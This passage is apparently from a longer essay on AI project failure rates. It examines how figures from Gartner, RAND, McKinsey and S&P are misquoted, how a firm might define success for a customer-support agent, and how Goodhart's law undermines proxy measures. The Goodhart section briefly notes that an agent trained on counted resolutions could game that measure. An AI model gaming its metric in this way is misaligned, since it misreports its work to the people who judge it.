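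Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, an extract from a book on AI projects, says that many articles restated the forecast as a claim that 85% of AI and machine learning projects "fail to deliver". It adds that it is hard to be certain where the statistic began. Another possible source is a remark reported in November 2017, three months before the forecast. Asay (2017), in *85% of big data projects fail*, quoted Gartner analyst Nick Heudecker as saying that the firm's earlier figure of 60% had been "too conservative" and that the real rate was "closer to 85 percent". Heudecker was talking about big data projects, which analyze very large collections of data and need not involve AI.

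The 60% figure also began as a prediction. Gartner (2015) forecast that through 2017, 60% of big data projects would not get past piloting and experimentation. Asay presented this as an estimate of how many fail. People may later have merged the two 85% figures because they matched and came from the same firm within a few months.

In October of the year it made its AI forecast, Gartner (2018) published a much more positive result from a survey of 307 organizations that were using or piloting AI in digital commerce, for purposes such as sorting customers into groups and detecting fraud. About 70% called their AI projects very or extremely successful. This doesn't refute the forecast, because a manager can be very pleased with a system that makes biased errors. The respondents were also involved in their organizations' strategic decisions on digital commerce, so many were probably judging projects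 they had helped to choose. But as a measure of how AI projects were doing in 2018, the 70% figure had an advantage over the 85% forecast because it came from asking organizations about their projects.

In the last year the forecast covered, another survey (Gartner, 2022) found that on average 54% of AI projects moved from pilot to production, meaning regular use. It did not measure how many of them had delivered erroneous outcomes.

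The misquotation was still circulating after the forecast period ended. Boudreau (2025) corrected it that November in *Why do AI Projects Fail?*, a post on a site for project managers. In the comments, Boudreau worried that people would also misquote Gartner's newer forecast that over 40% of agentic AI projects would be canceled by the end of 2027. The National CIO Review's headline, *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027*, has already changed "over 40%" to "most" and "canceled" to "fail".

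### RAND's 65 interviews and the 80%

The American research institute RAND was citing other people's estimates when it told newsletter readers that "by some estimates, more than 80 percent of AI projects fail", twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND is often credited with this finding, but the study it was introducing did not set out to measure a failure rate. For *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, published in 2024, researchers interviewed data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. According to the newsletter, there were 65 interviewees, each with at least five years' experience.

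A year earlier, Bojinov (2023) had used similar wording in a Harvard Business Review article, *Keep Your AI Projects on Track*. He wrote that some estimates put the failure rate "as high as 80%", almost double that of corporate IT projects a decade before. It isn't clear whether RAND relied on that article or both drew on an older source. But RAND wrote "more than 80 percent" and compared AI projects with IT projects in general, not with those of ten years earlier.

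The claim that AI projects fail "twice as often" as IT projects is hard to interpret. An 80% failure rate for AI projects would imply 40% for IT projects, but Standish classed 19% of IT projects as failed in 2015, or 71% including those it classed as challenged. Whether the claim holds depends on which of these definitions of failure is closer to the one behind the 80% figure, and people who quote the figure don't specify that.

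Later versions of the RAND figure add precise numbers that make it less accurate. MyBusinessFuture, a business site for German readers, credits RAND with finding that 80.3% of enterprise AI projects fail to deliver their business value. The decimal place makes the number look like a measurement, but RAND had mentioned only a rough estimate. Another claim, which circulated in 2026, is that RAND studied 2,400 AI projects, but RAND's own descriptions of the study do not support it.

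The interviews can suggest why projects fail, but the causes they identify also depend on who was interviewed. IntuitionLabs' *Enterprise AI Deployment Failures and Outcomes in 2026* (2026), a consultancy's comparison of the best-known studies, reports that 84% of RAND's interviewees named leadership as the primary source of failure. RAND interviewed data scientists and engineers, who see their leaders' mistakes up close. Executives might have put more of the blame on data scientists.

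IntuitionLabs sensibly argues that no single AI failure rate exists, because the studies differ in whom they cover and what they count, but its own article changes several denominators. It first gives 84% as a share of interviewees, then as a share of the reasons they cited. It also changes NANDA's 95% of organizations to 95% of organizations *piloting* generative AI, which would imply a success rate of 5% among them instead of 25%. If a careful comparison contains such errors, a figure in a presentation probably does too, so it is worth checking the original source before acting on it.

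### What the current figures count

Several newer figures come from larger samples. Gartner (April 2026) surveyed managers in infrastructure and operations, the departments that run an organization's servers, networks and IT support. McKinsey asked about AI's contribution to profit in *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), and S&P Global (2025) asked how many projects companies had abandoned. The widely quoted forecast about agents came from Gartner (2025).

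| Source | Result | Share of what | Time allowed | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, April 2026 | 28% fully succeed, 20% fail outright | AI use cases in infrastructure and operations | No fixed period given | 782 managers in that field |
| McKinsey, 2026 | 37% report some effect on operating profit | Survey respondents | Up to May or June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels |
| S&P Global, 2025 | 42% abandon most of their AI initiatives | Companies | Until production | 1,006 mid-level and senior staff |
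| S&P Global, 2025 | 46% scrapped | Proofs of concept at the average company | Until production | The same 1,006 |
| Gartner, June 2025 | Over 40% canceled | Agentic AI projects | Until the end of 2027 | Nobody, since it is a forecast |

The Gartner survey is the most informative of these because it has a middle category. In it, 28% of use cases fully succeed, 20% fail outright, and the remaining 52% do neither. A writer could accurately report either that 72% fall short of full success or that 80% avoid outright failure. In the same survey, 77% of managers had at least one success and 57% had at least one failure, so at least 34% had both, and it makes little sense to ask whether their organizations "succeed with AI".

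Gartner's definition of full success includes meeting expectations for return on investment, so its figures share a problem with the old IT figures, which compared projects with forecasts. Many of the managers who reported a failure said they had expected too much, too fast. The failures are still a warning about agents in particular, because managers most often saw them in software meant to repair IT systems by itself and in agents that manage work within and between systems.

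McKinsey's 37% is about the profit of a whole company, which is much further removed from a project. A company can have ten useful AI tools and no visible change in its profit, because the gains are small next to everything else that affects profit or because employees spend the time they save on other work. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. The two answers are compatible, but both are opinions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the respondents came from 97 nations and every level of seniority, and an engineer or a sales manager may have little idea what AI did to the whole company's profit. It also reports that only 12% of respondents said their organizations were scaling up agents in IT, the department where this was most common, which is a reason not to read the 37% as a verdict on agents.

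S&P Global's 42% is the share of companies that abandon more than half of their AI projects. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of projects abandoned, as IntuitionLabs does. The figure attracted attention because it had been 17% a year earlier, a rise that Fortune (2025) connected with company leaders growing tired of repeated AI failures. But the share of companies can jump when the share of projects abandoned hardly changes. Imagine ten companies with 20 proofs of concept each (small early tests of whether an idea can work). If every company goes from scrapping nine to scrapping eleven, the share of projects scrapped rises from 45% to 55%, while the share of companies scrapping more than half rises from zero to 100%. The real change was surely less tidy, but a rise from 17% to 42% doesn't mean that AI projects became two and a half times as likely to fail.

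The 46% is a better guide to individual projects, and it looks less alarming beside Gartner's 2022 survey, which found that 54% of AI projects went from pilot to production. That result was presented as a sign of progress, even though it means 46% of projects did not reach production, while the newer 46% was presented as a sign of trouble. The exact match must be a coincidence, because the two firms asked different people about different kinds of AI, and a project that hasn't reached production hasn't always been scrapped.

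A tool can still fail after it reaches production. In another survey, Gartner (2025) asked how long AI projects stay in use. Among leaders of organizations with long-established AI practices, 45% said their projects remained in production for three years or more, compared with 20% where AI was less established. But the results came out in June 2025, so a project that had already run for three years must have started before ChatGPT existed, and the survey is very limited evidence about today's agents. Any study that follows projects for several years will likewise be studying older technology.

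Scale is also a poor substitute for success. IBM's *Why AI projects fail* cites the company's 2025 survey of chief executives, which found that just 16% of AI initiatives had scaled across the whole enterprise. But a tool that checks contracts for a legal team of twelve may do all that anyone wanted without spreading to the rest of the company.

Studies of successes also have a selection problem. *Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) covers 51 deployments in depth, all chosen because they had delivered business value. That is a reasonable way to learn how successful companies work, but it makes the sample's success rate 100% by design. GAO's nine contracts similarly included some already known to have gone wrong.

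The support firm's agent could fall in almost any cell of the table, depending on the survey. S&P Global's would not count it as abandoned, because it is in production. Gartner's would count it as a full success only if it had met the promised return. McKinsey's classification would depend on whether the respondent believed that 7,000 counted resolutions a month had raised the firm's profit. None of the three surveys would measure how many customers still had their problem.

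### A forecast is not yet a result

In its forecast about agents, Gartner attributes the expected cancellations to rising costs, unclear business value and inadequate risk controls. These reasons are plausible, but the announcement doesn't explain how the analysts got from them to 40%. Its only data on what organizations were doing come from a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Of these, 19% said their organization had invested significantly in agentic AI, 42% conservatively and 8% not at all, while the rest were waiting or unsure. The poll shows how much interest there was at the time, but nobody in it reported a cancellation.

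It is also unclear which projects belong in the denominator. In the same announcement, Gartner complained that many suppliers had relabeled chatbots and older automation software as agents, and it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were genuine. Counting canceled projects that used relabeled products would make the forecast more likely to come true, but readers would learn little about real agents from the result.

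Part of the reasoning is also out of date. Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said that the models of mid-2025 were too immature to achieve complex business goals by themselves, and models have improved a great deal since. But the forecast has another year to run, and costs and weak risk controls could still lead to many cancellations, so it may yet come true.

In an earlier forecast, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. MyBusinessFuture writes that Gartner later put the actual share at more than half. The same article includes the doubtful 80.3% figure, so it would be unwise to rely on this claim without seeing Gartner's own data. If the claim is correct, Gartner underestimated how many projects companies would abandon, but we still wouldn't know whether the companies were right to stop.

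### Why canceling a pilot can be a good result

A pilot is meant to show whether an idea is worth more money, so it has done its job if the organization stops funding an idea that isn't. In *85 Percent of Data & AI Projects Fail!*, Sharma accepts the misquoted 85% but argues that it may be nothing to be ashamed of, because pilots and proofs of concept are meant to "kill bad ideas early". An organization that never cancels a pilot is probably testing only safe ideas or continuing with bad ones.

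Whether a cancellation was good depends on when and why it happened. Stopping an agent before launch because it could issue refunds without adequate limits may prevent a large loss. Gartner's forecast counts that the same as stopping the agent for that reason after a year of wrong refunds, which is plainly worse. The abandonment rate would be more useful if companies also reported how much they had spent before stopping.

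Sometimes a tool fails and the organization still gets what it wanted. A corporate lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized contract analysis tool, but she drafted with ChatGPT because its results were better. The firm should count the specialized tool as a failure and the money as wasted, but the lawyer still found a way to draft with AI for about $20 a month.

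Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would leave out how much each project gained or lost. Suppose a company starts 20 AI projects. It stops 19 of them early, at a loss of $0.1 million each, and the remaining one gains $10 million after its own costs. The failure rate is 95%. The total is

$10 million − (19 × $0.1 million) = $8.1 million.

The company did very well overall, even though its portfolio's failure rate would look terrible if reported alone. Changing the amounts gained or lost on each project could change the total substantially without changing the failure rate.

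| What happened to the 20 projects | Failure rate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 19 lose $0.1 million each, one gains $10 million | 95% | +$8.1 million |
| 19 lose $1 million each, one gains $10 million | 95% | −$9.0 million |
| 19 gain $0.1 million each, one loses $10 million | 5% | −$8.1 million |

In the second row, the company let each failed project run until it had cost $1 million. The failure rate is the same as in the first row, but the company lost $9 million. It would have broken even if each failure had cost about $0.53 million, so stopping failures early made the difference between a large profit and a large loss. The third row shows the danger that Flyvbjerg and Budzier found in IT projects, where a few extreme cases can outweigh all the ordinary ones. A manager rewarded for a high success rate would prefer the third portfolio to the first.

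The example should not be used to justify any number of failed pilots in the hope that the next one will bring in $10 million, because most companies have no guarantee that such a project exists. The support firm can't use this argument at all if it has only one agent. When there is a big success, the total depends almost entirely on the figure reported for that project, which often comes from the team that ran it. If the real gain in the first row was $1.5 million instead of $10 million, the company lost $0.4 million on its 20 projects.

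## Write down the intended result before deployment

The same AI project can show a gain of $10 million or $1.5 million, depending on what the organization counts. People agree on what to count more easily before they have results to defend. Some evidence, such as how many problems employees solved before the agent took over, is also hard to collect later.

### What makes a project successful

Project managers have traditionally judged a project by the iron triangle, meaning whether it finished on time, stayed within budget and delivered the promised quality or features. Standish's original definition of success was a strict version of this test. Atkinson (1999), in *Project management*, called the three criteria "two best guesses and a phenomenon". Time and cost are guesses because managers estimate them when they know least about the project, and quality is a phenomenon because it depends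 on people's attitudes and beliefs, which often change during the project. A team can meet all three criteria and still deliver a system that customers don't use and sponsors don't like.

Atkinson thought the triangle was incomplete rather than wrong, and for some projects, such as one tied to the millennium, the deadline does matter most. He proposed also judging the quality of the system itself, its benefits to the organization, and its benefits to everyone else it affects. These criteria matter even more for agents than for ordinary software, because an agent's work only begins at launch and may change afterwards, for instance when the supplier replaces the underlying model. But Atkinson didn't rank his criteria, so they don't settle whether a support agent that raises profits but annoys customers has succeeded.

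In *The logical framework method for defining project success*, Baccarini (1999) ranked project objectives in four levels: inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. Inputs and outputs concern how well people managed the project, while purpose and goal concern the product. Collins and Baccarini explain in *Project Success* that the product matters more, so a project can run late and over budget and still succeed, but good management is unlikely to save a product that doesn't serve its purpose.

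For the support firm, the purpose is to solve customers' problems, and the goal is to lower total cost and keep customers. The output, in Baccarini's sense, is the finished agent. Baccarini has no separate level for the thousands of replies and refunds the agent produces, although it can make a mistake in any of them.

Collins and Baccarini also surveyed 150 Australian project managers in 1999. Asked what success meant, 45% mentioned only time, cost and quality. But when the managers rated a list of eight criteria, they put satisfying the owner's needs first. The survey is old and only 18% of those contacted replied, so the percentages may not hold today. It still suggests that people who write down their aims from memory may leave out the one they care about most.

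The Project Management Institute (PMI), a professional body, now uses a much broader definition. According to PMI's *Reframing Project Success* (2024), successful projects "deliver value that was worth the effort and expense". PMI asked nearly 10,000 people to rate their last project by this definition from 0 to 10. A 9 or 10 counts as a success and 0 to 6 as a failure (Walker, *Project Success*, 2026). By this rule, 48% of projects succeeded and 12% failed.

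This definition sensibly allows an agent that launched late to succeed. But the score measures opinions of value, so an executive could give the support agent a 9 without hearing from the customers who gave up on it. Walker, writing for PMI, lists "manage perceptions" among the habits of professionals whose projects score well. Managing perceptions may mean explaining real benefits clearly, but it could also raise the score when the benefits are small.

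Organizations can check such ratings against what happens after the project. In *Assessing IT Project Success*, Varajão and Trigo surveyed 193 IT project managers about projects that had ended at least six months earlier. About 90% rated their project above the middle of the scale, and 82% said the client was still using what they had delivered. Most of the managers worked for the suppliers, but their clients could at least confirm continued use. Continued use is weaker evidence of success for an AI support agent, because customers may have no other way to reach the firm.

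### How teams end up working toward the wrong goal

RAND interviewed engineers and data scientists about failed AI projects, and they often blamed the instructions they had received. *AI Apocalypse*, a blog post about the study, quotes RAND's conclusion that misunderstandings about a project's "intent and purpose" are the most common reason for failure.

ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* describes an example from RAND in which business leaders ask for an algorithm to set a product's price. They need the price with the greatest profit margin, but the data scientists don't know this and may build a model that finds the price that sells the most items. That model could lose the company money even if it passed every technical test.

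For *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (2024), Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran followed AI developers for four years at a fashion company they call Weave. Most of the developers' briefs described a general problem or named a metric to optimize. The study compares two projects by the same developers, one successful and one not.

In the successful project, executives wanted to improve how Weave distributed about 5,000 products a week among some 180 stores. Ten employees, called allocators, made these decisions and all reported to the same manager. They showed the developers how they worked, including when they overrode the sales forecasts, and suggested what kind of tool would help. Weave rolled out the resulting tool widely.

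The other project began with an instruction to improve "retail productivity", the ratio of a store's sales to its payroll. The developers weren't sure what they were supposed to optimize, so they asked the finance managers, who worked in the same office. The finance managers had noticed that stores with similar sales had different payroll costs. They had no firm explanation, but they suspected that some store managers were bad at scheduling staff, so the developers set out to improve scheduling. The developers hoped to interview nine store managers but reached five, who had little time for them and considered scheduling a minor part of the job. People gave conflicting accounts of how scheduling worked. After more than two years, senior management told the developers to stop.

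Narayanan and colleagues blame the failure on the difficulty of finding and reaching people with the right knowledge. Two projects are too few to determine how much each cause contributed. The researchers don't argue that the goal was wrong, but it looks doubtful too. Suppose a store sells $10,000 of goods a day and pays its staff $1,000, a ratio of 10. It cuts payroll to $700, and sales fall to $8,000 because customers can't find anyone to fetch their size. The ratio rises to 11.4. If the goods cost the company half of what customers pay, the store loses $1,000 in gross profit to save $300 in wages.

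The executives hoped for the highest revenue at the lowest payroll cost. If extra staff bring in extra sales, no schedule can achieve both, so someone had to decide how much profit each additional paid hour should bring in. A better algorithm or more interviews could not have replaced that decision.

Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail* (2025), a summary of the study, suggests that Weave might have done better to start with the 10 or 20 worst-performing stores. That would have made it easier to find out why payroll costs differed. Weave would still have needed a good definition of "worst-performing", and it might have chosen the wrong stores if it had used the ratio.

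### Whose intention counts

At Weave, the finance managers watched the payroll ratio while the store managers mainly tried to maximize sales, so the same tool could have satisfied one group but not the other. RAND found a similar split at universities, where researchers considered an AI project a success only if it led to a publication, however useful it was in practice.

An organization therefore needs to name the person who will decide whether the agent has succeeded. It should also make someone responsible for each part of the result, as the University of Waterloo's *Defining project/program success* does for the university's projects. The team, for example, is responsible for whether the project delivered what people asked for.

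At the support firm, the finance director wants lower costs. Support employees want fewer repetitive questions, but they may not want to spend the whole day on the angriest customers and the hardest cases. Customers want their problems solved, and some want to talk to a person. The firm could let its chief operating officer make the final decision and record what the others want. Customers don't decide whether the firm keeps the agent, but the firm needs to ask them whether their problems were solved, because they know best.

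General wording can hide a disagreement. Everyone at the firm would probably support "better service at lower cost". To check whether they agree on what that means, someone can show the executives hypothetical results before launch and ask whether they would keep the agent. Suppose the total cost falls by 25%, but the share of customers whose problems get solved falls by four percentage points. If the finance director would keep the agent and the head of support would drop it, the firm has found an important disagreement with little effort.

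The people who build the agent should take part in this exercise. Atkinson cites research on the gaps between what a customer needs, what the customer asks for, what the team understands and what it plans. Developers who hear the executives argue over an invented result are less likely to guess wrong about what the executives want. The employees who now do the work should also take part, and they will need time for it. *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here's How to Support Them* (Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg, 2026) makes the same point about company-wide AI systems, which depend on experts' willingness to commit time and energy.

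### From the agent's output to the intended result

The logical framework, which Baccarini used for his four levels, is a planning method that links a project's activities to the changes it should bring about. Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979) is an early manual for it. Users of the framework also write down the assumptions that progress depends on but managers can't control. INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2024), a guide to monitoring and evaluation, notes that people sometimes call the assumptions the most important part, yet often take them the least seriously.

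The support firm's chain might look like this:

| Link | Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replies or acts, so the customer's problem is solved | The action takes effect and deals with the real problem | The payment system rejects the refund |
| The problem is solved, so employees spend less time on it | Employees don't have to check or repeat the work | Customers phone to make sure the agent was right |
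| Employees spend less time, so total cost falls | The firm pays for fewer hours or uses them for other necessary work | The same people work the same shifts with less to do |
| The problem is solved, so the customer stays | Customers care more about the solution than about who provides it | Some leave because they can't reach a person |

The third link is easy to overlook because it doesn't depend on how well the agent works. *Benefits Management*, a book by John Ward and Elizabeth Daniel, sets out a method for getting value from IT investments that addresses this link. The method starts with the organization's objectives, then works back to the benefits that would meet them, the changes people must make in how they work, and finally the technology. Each benefit has an owner and a way to measure it. Under this method, the support firm would have to name a manager who will change the staffing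 plan once the agent frees up time. Without that change, the agent could add to the firm's costs even if it saved thousands of hours.

The chain can also help explain a disappointing result. The UK's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* says an evaluation should establish whether an intervention had effects, and how and why it had them. If total cost does not fall, the support firm can check each link in turn. It might find that the agent solved most problems but that nobody changed the shifts, in which case replacing the agent would be a mistake.

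### A threshold, a date and a reason to stop

"Lower total cost" is too vague to judge, because a saving of $1 would satisfy it. The firm should set a threshold at the smallest saving that would make the agent worth the effort and risk. It should then report the actual result beside that threshold, because a near miss and a disaster call for different responses, and the Chaos figures did not distinguish between them.

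Different results should be checked on different dates. Atkinson cites a study of 127 projects which suggested that the effect on customers is measurable within a couple of weeks, business success after one to two years, and preparation for the future after four or five. The support firm can find out within weeks whether customers got their refunds, but not whether they will renew their contracts. RAND recommends that leaders commit a team to a problem for at least a year, which is reasonable for building a system, but a firm shouldn't have to keep a harmful agent running that long.

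Some harms are unacceptable and should end the trial no matter how much the agent saves. If the agent shows one customer's data to another, for example, the firm shouldn't weigh this against a month of cheaper refunds, as it would an ordinary cost. The firm should list only a few such harms, because a long list would either stop every agent or lead people to ignore it.

A stopping rule specifies what will happen if the agent causes such a harm or misses its threshold, and who has the power to act. The UK government's Evaluation Task Force (2026) aims to inform decisions on whether programs should be "continued, expanded, modified or stopped". An organization can decide in advance which results would lead to each of those four choices, because otherwise a poor result may lead only to a request for more time.

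### Why the date on the document matters

An organization that picks its measures after seeing the results can make a useless agent look good without lying. Suppose the agent has no effect, the firm tracks ten independent measures, and each has a 5% chance of showing a clear improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

If the team then presents that measure as the one that mattered all along, nobody outside the team can tell that the result was due to chance. Researchers guard against this by preregistering a study, which means recording their aims and methods before they have results. The 2026 edition of the British government's Magenta Book made preregistration an expectation for government evaluations. It calls for "proportionate preregistration" (HM Treasury, 2026), so a small trial needs less paperwork than a national program. For a company, one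 page may be enough if someone outside the project keeps a dated copy.

Planning early also helps organizations get better evidence. The Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions advises considering evaluation as early as possible when designing an AI intervention. Before launch, the support firm can still record its current costs and decide which customers will stay on the old process.

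Writing down the intended result is useful mainly because people can then check whether the project achieved it. It is less clear whether it also makes a project more likely to succeed. PMI found that only 37% of projects defined their success criteria at the start, set up a system to measure performance and tracked it throughout. The net score of these projects, the percentage of successes minus the percentage of failures, was nearly double that of the others. But well-run projects probably do all three things and also succeed for other reasons. Standish, as mentioned earlier, found lower success rates among projects with precise goals. Neither result is strong evidence about cause and effect.

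### What to do when the aim changes

An organization often can't know exactly what it wants from an agent until it has used one. Suppose the support firm discovers in the third month that many customers write in because its invoices are confusing. Redesigning the invoice would be better than having the agent explain it thousands of times. But the easiest contacts would then disappear, and the share of problems solved might fall even though customers were better off. A firm that stuck rigidly to its original target would have a reason to keep the bad invoice.

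British government guidance allows for this kind of learning. The new edition of the Magenta Book has an annex on "test and learn", which Civil Service World's *Treasury publishes 'significantly revised' Magenta Book* describes as a way to adapt interventions repeatedly before a full-scale impact assessment. The support firm could use its first few weeks this way and write its final thresholds afterwards, as long as it doesn't count those weeks as evidence of success.

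Later changes are acceptable too, if the firm dates each revision, gives the reason and notes which results the people making the change had already seen. It should then report against both the old and new versions, as Standish did in 2015 when it published success rates under both definitions. In the invoice example, the firm would report that the share of problems solved had fallen and that far fewer customers had a problem. Readers could then decide whether the change was reasonable.

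If the firm revises its target after disappointing results, it can use the new target for the next six months, but it should still judge the previous six against the original. A firm that wanted a 15% saving and got 9% may have good reasons to accept 9% and continue. Its report should still include the fact that it missed the original target.

### The support firm's statement

Suppose the support firm wrote the following page before it launched the agent.

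| Item | What the firm agreed |
|---|---|
| Intended result | Solve customers' problems at lower total cost without losing customers |
| Who decides | The chief operating officer, after hearing from finance, support employees and a sample of customers |
| Cases covered | All 10,000 contacts a month sent to the agent, including those it passes to employees and those that customers abandon |
| Meaning of "solved" | The customer no longer has the problem 14 days after first writing in, whether the agent or an employee solved it |
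| Comparison | Similar contacts that employees continue to handle without the agent |
| Thresholds | Total cost per contact at least 15% lower; share of problems solved no more than 1 percentage point lower; share of customers leaving no more than 0.5 points higher |
| Costs included | The agent's fees, employees' time, extra phone calls, supervision and the cost of mistakes |
| Dates | Cost and problems solved after six months; customers leaving after twelve |
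| Assumption most in doubt | The support manager will reduce paid hours, or move them to other necessary work, as the agent frees up time |
| Unacceptable harm | The agent deletes an account without a request or shows one customer's data to another |
| Stopping rule | Pause the agent the same day after one confirmed case of unacceptable harm. Stop it after six months if it misses the threshold for cost or problems solved, unless the chief operating officer gives written reasons to modify it and continue |
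| Revisions | Date and explain each one, and report against both versions |
| Record | The internal auditor keeps a signed copy from before launch |

The firm chose the exact numbers itself, and another organization might reasonably choose stricter ones. A hospital, for example, might not accept any fall in the share of problems solved. The support firm allows a fall of one percentage point because it considers a 15% saving worth a very small loss of quality. Writing this down lets others disagree before customers are affected.

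The firm counts a problem as solved even if an employee finished the job, because the customer's need is the same either way and the cost threshold already includes the employee's time.

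## Choose measures that still work once the agent is judged by them

The support firm will judge its agent on cost and problems solved after six months, and on customers leaving after twelve. Until then, its managers will choose between versions of the agent using a quicker measure, such as the share of conversations counted as resolved. Even if that share matched solved problems in old records, Goodhart's law suggests that it may stop matching them once managers use it to choose versions.

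The British economist Charles Goodhart described the law in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four mechanisms behind it: selection on noise, extreme values, mistaken causation and an adversary. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems, lists the same four. Distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies.

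### Selection on noise

Suppose the firm tests 20 versions of the agent. Each has a true value, the share of problems it would solve in the long run, and these true values have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of one percentage point. The firm sees only a score, which is the true value plus noise, such as luck in which contacts a version received. If the noise has the same variance as the true values, and both are independent and follow a bell curve, the real part of any measured lead is on average

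variance of true value ÷ (variance of true value + variance of noise) = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = ½.

On average, the best of 20 scores lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The two variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 points. The best-scoring version therefore looks 1.87 × 1.41 ≈ 2.6 points better than the average version, but its true advantage averages only 1.3 points.

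The firm's own tests could be noisier than this. If it divides one month's 10,000 contacts among the 20 versions, each gets 500. At a rate of about 70%, chance alone then gives the scores a standard deviation of about two points. The winner looks 4.3 points better than average but is really about 0.8 points better. Reducing the noise to one point would take about 2,100 contacts per version, or more than four months of contacts.

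This is the mildest of the four problems, because the winner is still better than average. *Embedded Agency* calls it seemingly the easiest to beat, since the firm can use Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score. Retesting the winner on new contacts also helps, but it corrects only for luck. A version that scores well because its farewell message discourages customers from writing back will score well again.

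The mild result also depends on the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same model, in which a measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. When very large discrepancies are more common than very large true values, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. Suppose most versions' scores are off by a point or two, but a few have a fault that closes every contact after ten minutes of silence, which adds 20 points to their scores. No version without the fault is 20 points better than the rest, so the faulty ones get the top scores. The firm should inspect a version with a surprisingly high score before adopting it.

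### Extreme values, mistaken causes and adversaries

A proxy can also fail because the firm pushes it beyond the range in its old data. Employees who passed 5% of contacts to a colleague may have solved more problems than those who passed on 15%, because they knew the products better. An agent that passes on no contacts would keep handling problems that only an employee can fix. The old data include nobody at 0%, so the firm could not have predicted this failure from them. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of failure as harder to anticipate because the system's behavior changes sharply. The firm can reduce this risk by setting a target range, such as 5% to 10%, instead of aiming for the lowest possible rate.

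In other cases the proxy and the aim rise together without one causing the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of what happens when developers optimize a language model against an automated score, gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but selecting for length can make answers longer without making them better. The support firm might notice that employees who sent a link to a help article usually solved the problem. If they sent links mainly when the problem was easy, telling the agent to send one every time will achieve little. The firm can test whether the links help by adding them to a random half of the replies.

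Finally, someone may exploit the measure. A supplier that charges for each counted resolution could have the agent end conversations early. Customers may learn that the agent grants a refund to anyone who threatens to leave a bad rating. The agent can also exploit the measure if its training rewards it for marking contacts as solved. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not study this case because the models of 2022 were not capable enough for such strategies, and it warned that its results might not hold once models became capable enough. The best protection is to deny control of the measure to anyone who gains from a high score, including the agent.

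### Look at the actions that raise the measure

Economists studying pay found the same problem. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered employees who divide their effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A larger bonus for a measured task draws effort away from the others. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a fixed salary can be better than any bonus.

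George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) shows that a measure is suitable for rewarding people only if the actions that raise it also advance the aim. It isn't enough for the measure and the aim to have moved together in the past. A team that keeps whichever version of an AI agent scores highest creates much the same pressure as a bonus.

Suppose the team at the support firm is considering four changes, with these effects per month:

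| Possible change | Counted resolutions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question before answering | +100 | +150 |
| Contact the courier about lost parcels | 0 | +200 |
| Close a contact after an hour of silence instead of a day | +300 | 0 |
| Make the route to an employee harder to find | +400 | −100 |

If the team has time for two changes and wants the highest count, it will choose the last two. The dashboard count will rise from 7,000 to 7,700, but 100 fewer customers will have their problems solved. The first two changes would solve 350 more problems but raise the count only to 7,100. The team could not spot this danger in old records, because the employees who used to answer these contacts had no way to make themselves harder to find.

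The firm won't know the exact numbers in advance, but it can draw up the list. Support employees are good people to ask because they probably know every way to make a contact disappear from a queue. If the easiest ways to raise a measure do nothing for customers, the firm should not use that measure to choose between versions, no matter how well it tracked the aim before.

### What medicine learned from surrogate endpoints

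Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quick measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. In a cancer trial, for example, they may measure tumor size because waiting to see who survives would take years.

The best-known warning comes from heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, reasonably assuming that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

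Extra heartbeats really were linked to deaths, so more data on the two would not have prevented the mistake. But the extra beats may have been largely a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs could themselves disturb the heart's rhythm. A quick measure can improve for every patient while the treatment does harm in another way.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice had set out a criterion that rules this out. Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received must tell us nothing more about the final outcome. In symbols,

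W ⊥ Y | S,

where W is the treatment, Y the final outcome and S the surrogate, and ⊥ means "is independent of". For the support firm, this would mean that two customers with the same short-term results are equally likely to stay, whether the agent or an employee served them. The criterion fails if some customers leave because they dislike dealing with a machine, even when it solves their problem.

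### Predicting a late outcome from several early ones

A single short-term measure is unlikely to capture the whole effect of a treatment, so *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several to predict the long-term outcome. The researchers use an older dataset, which contains people's short-term and long-term results, to learn how the first predict the second. They then predict the long-term outcome for everyone in a newer experiment that has only short-term results so far. The estimated long-term effect is the difference between the average predictions for the treatment and control groups.

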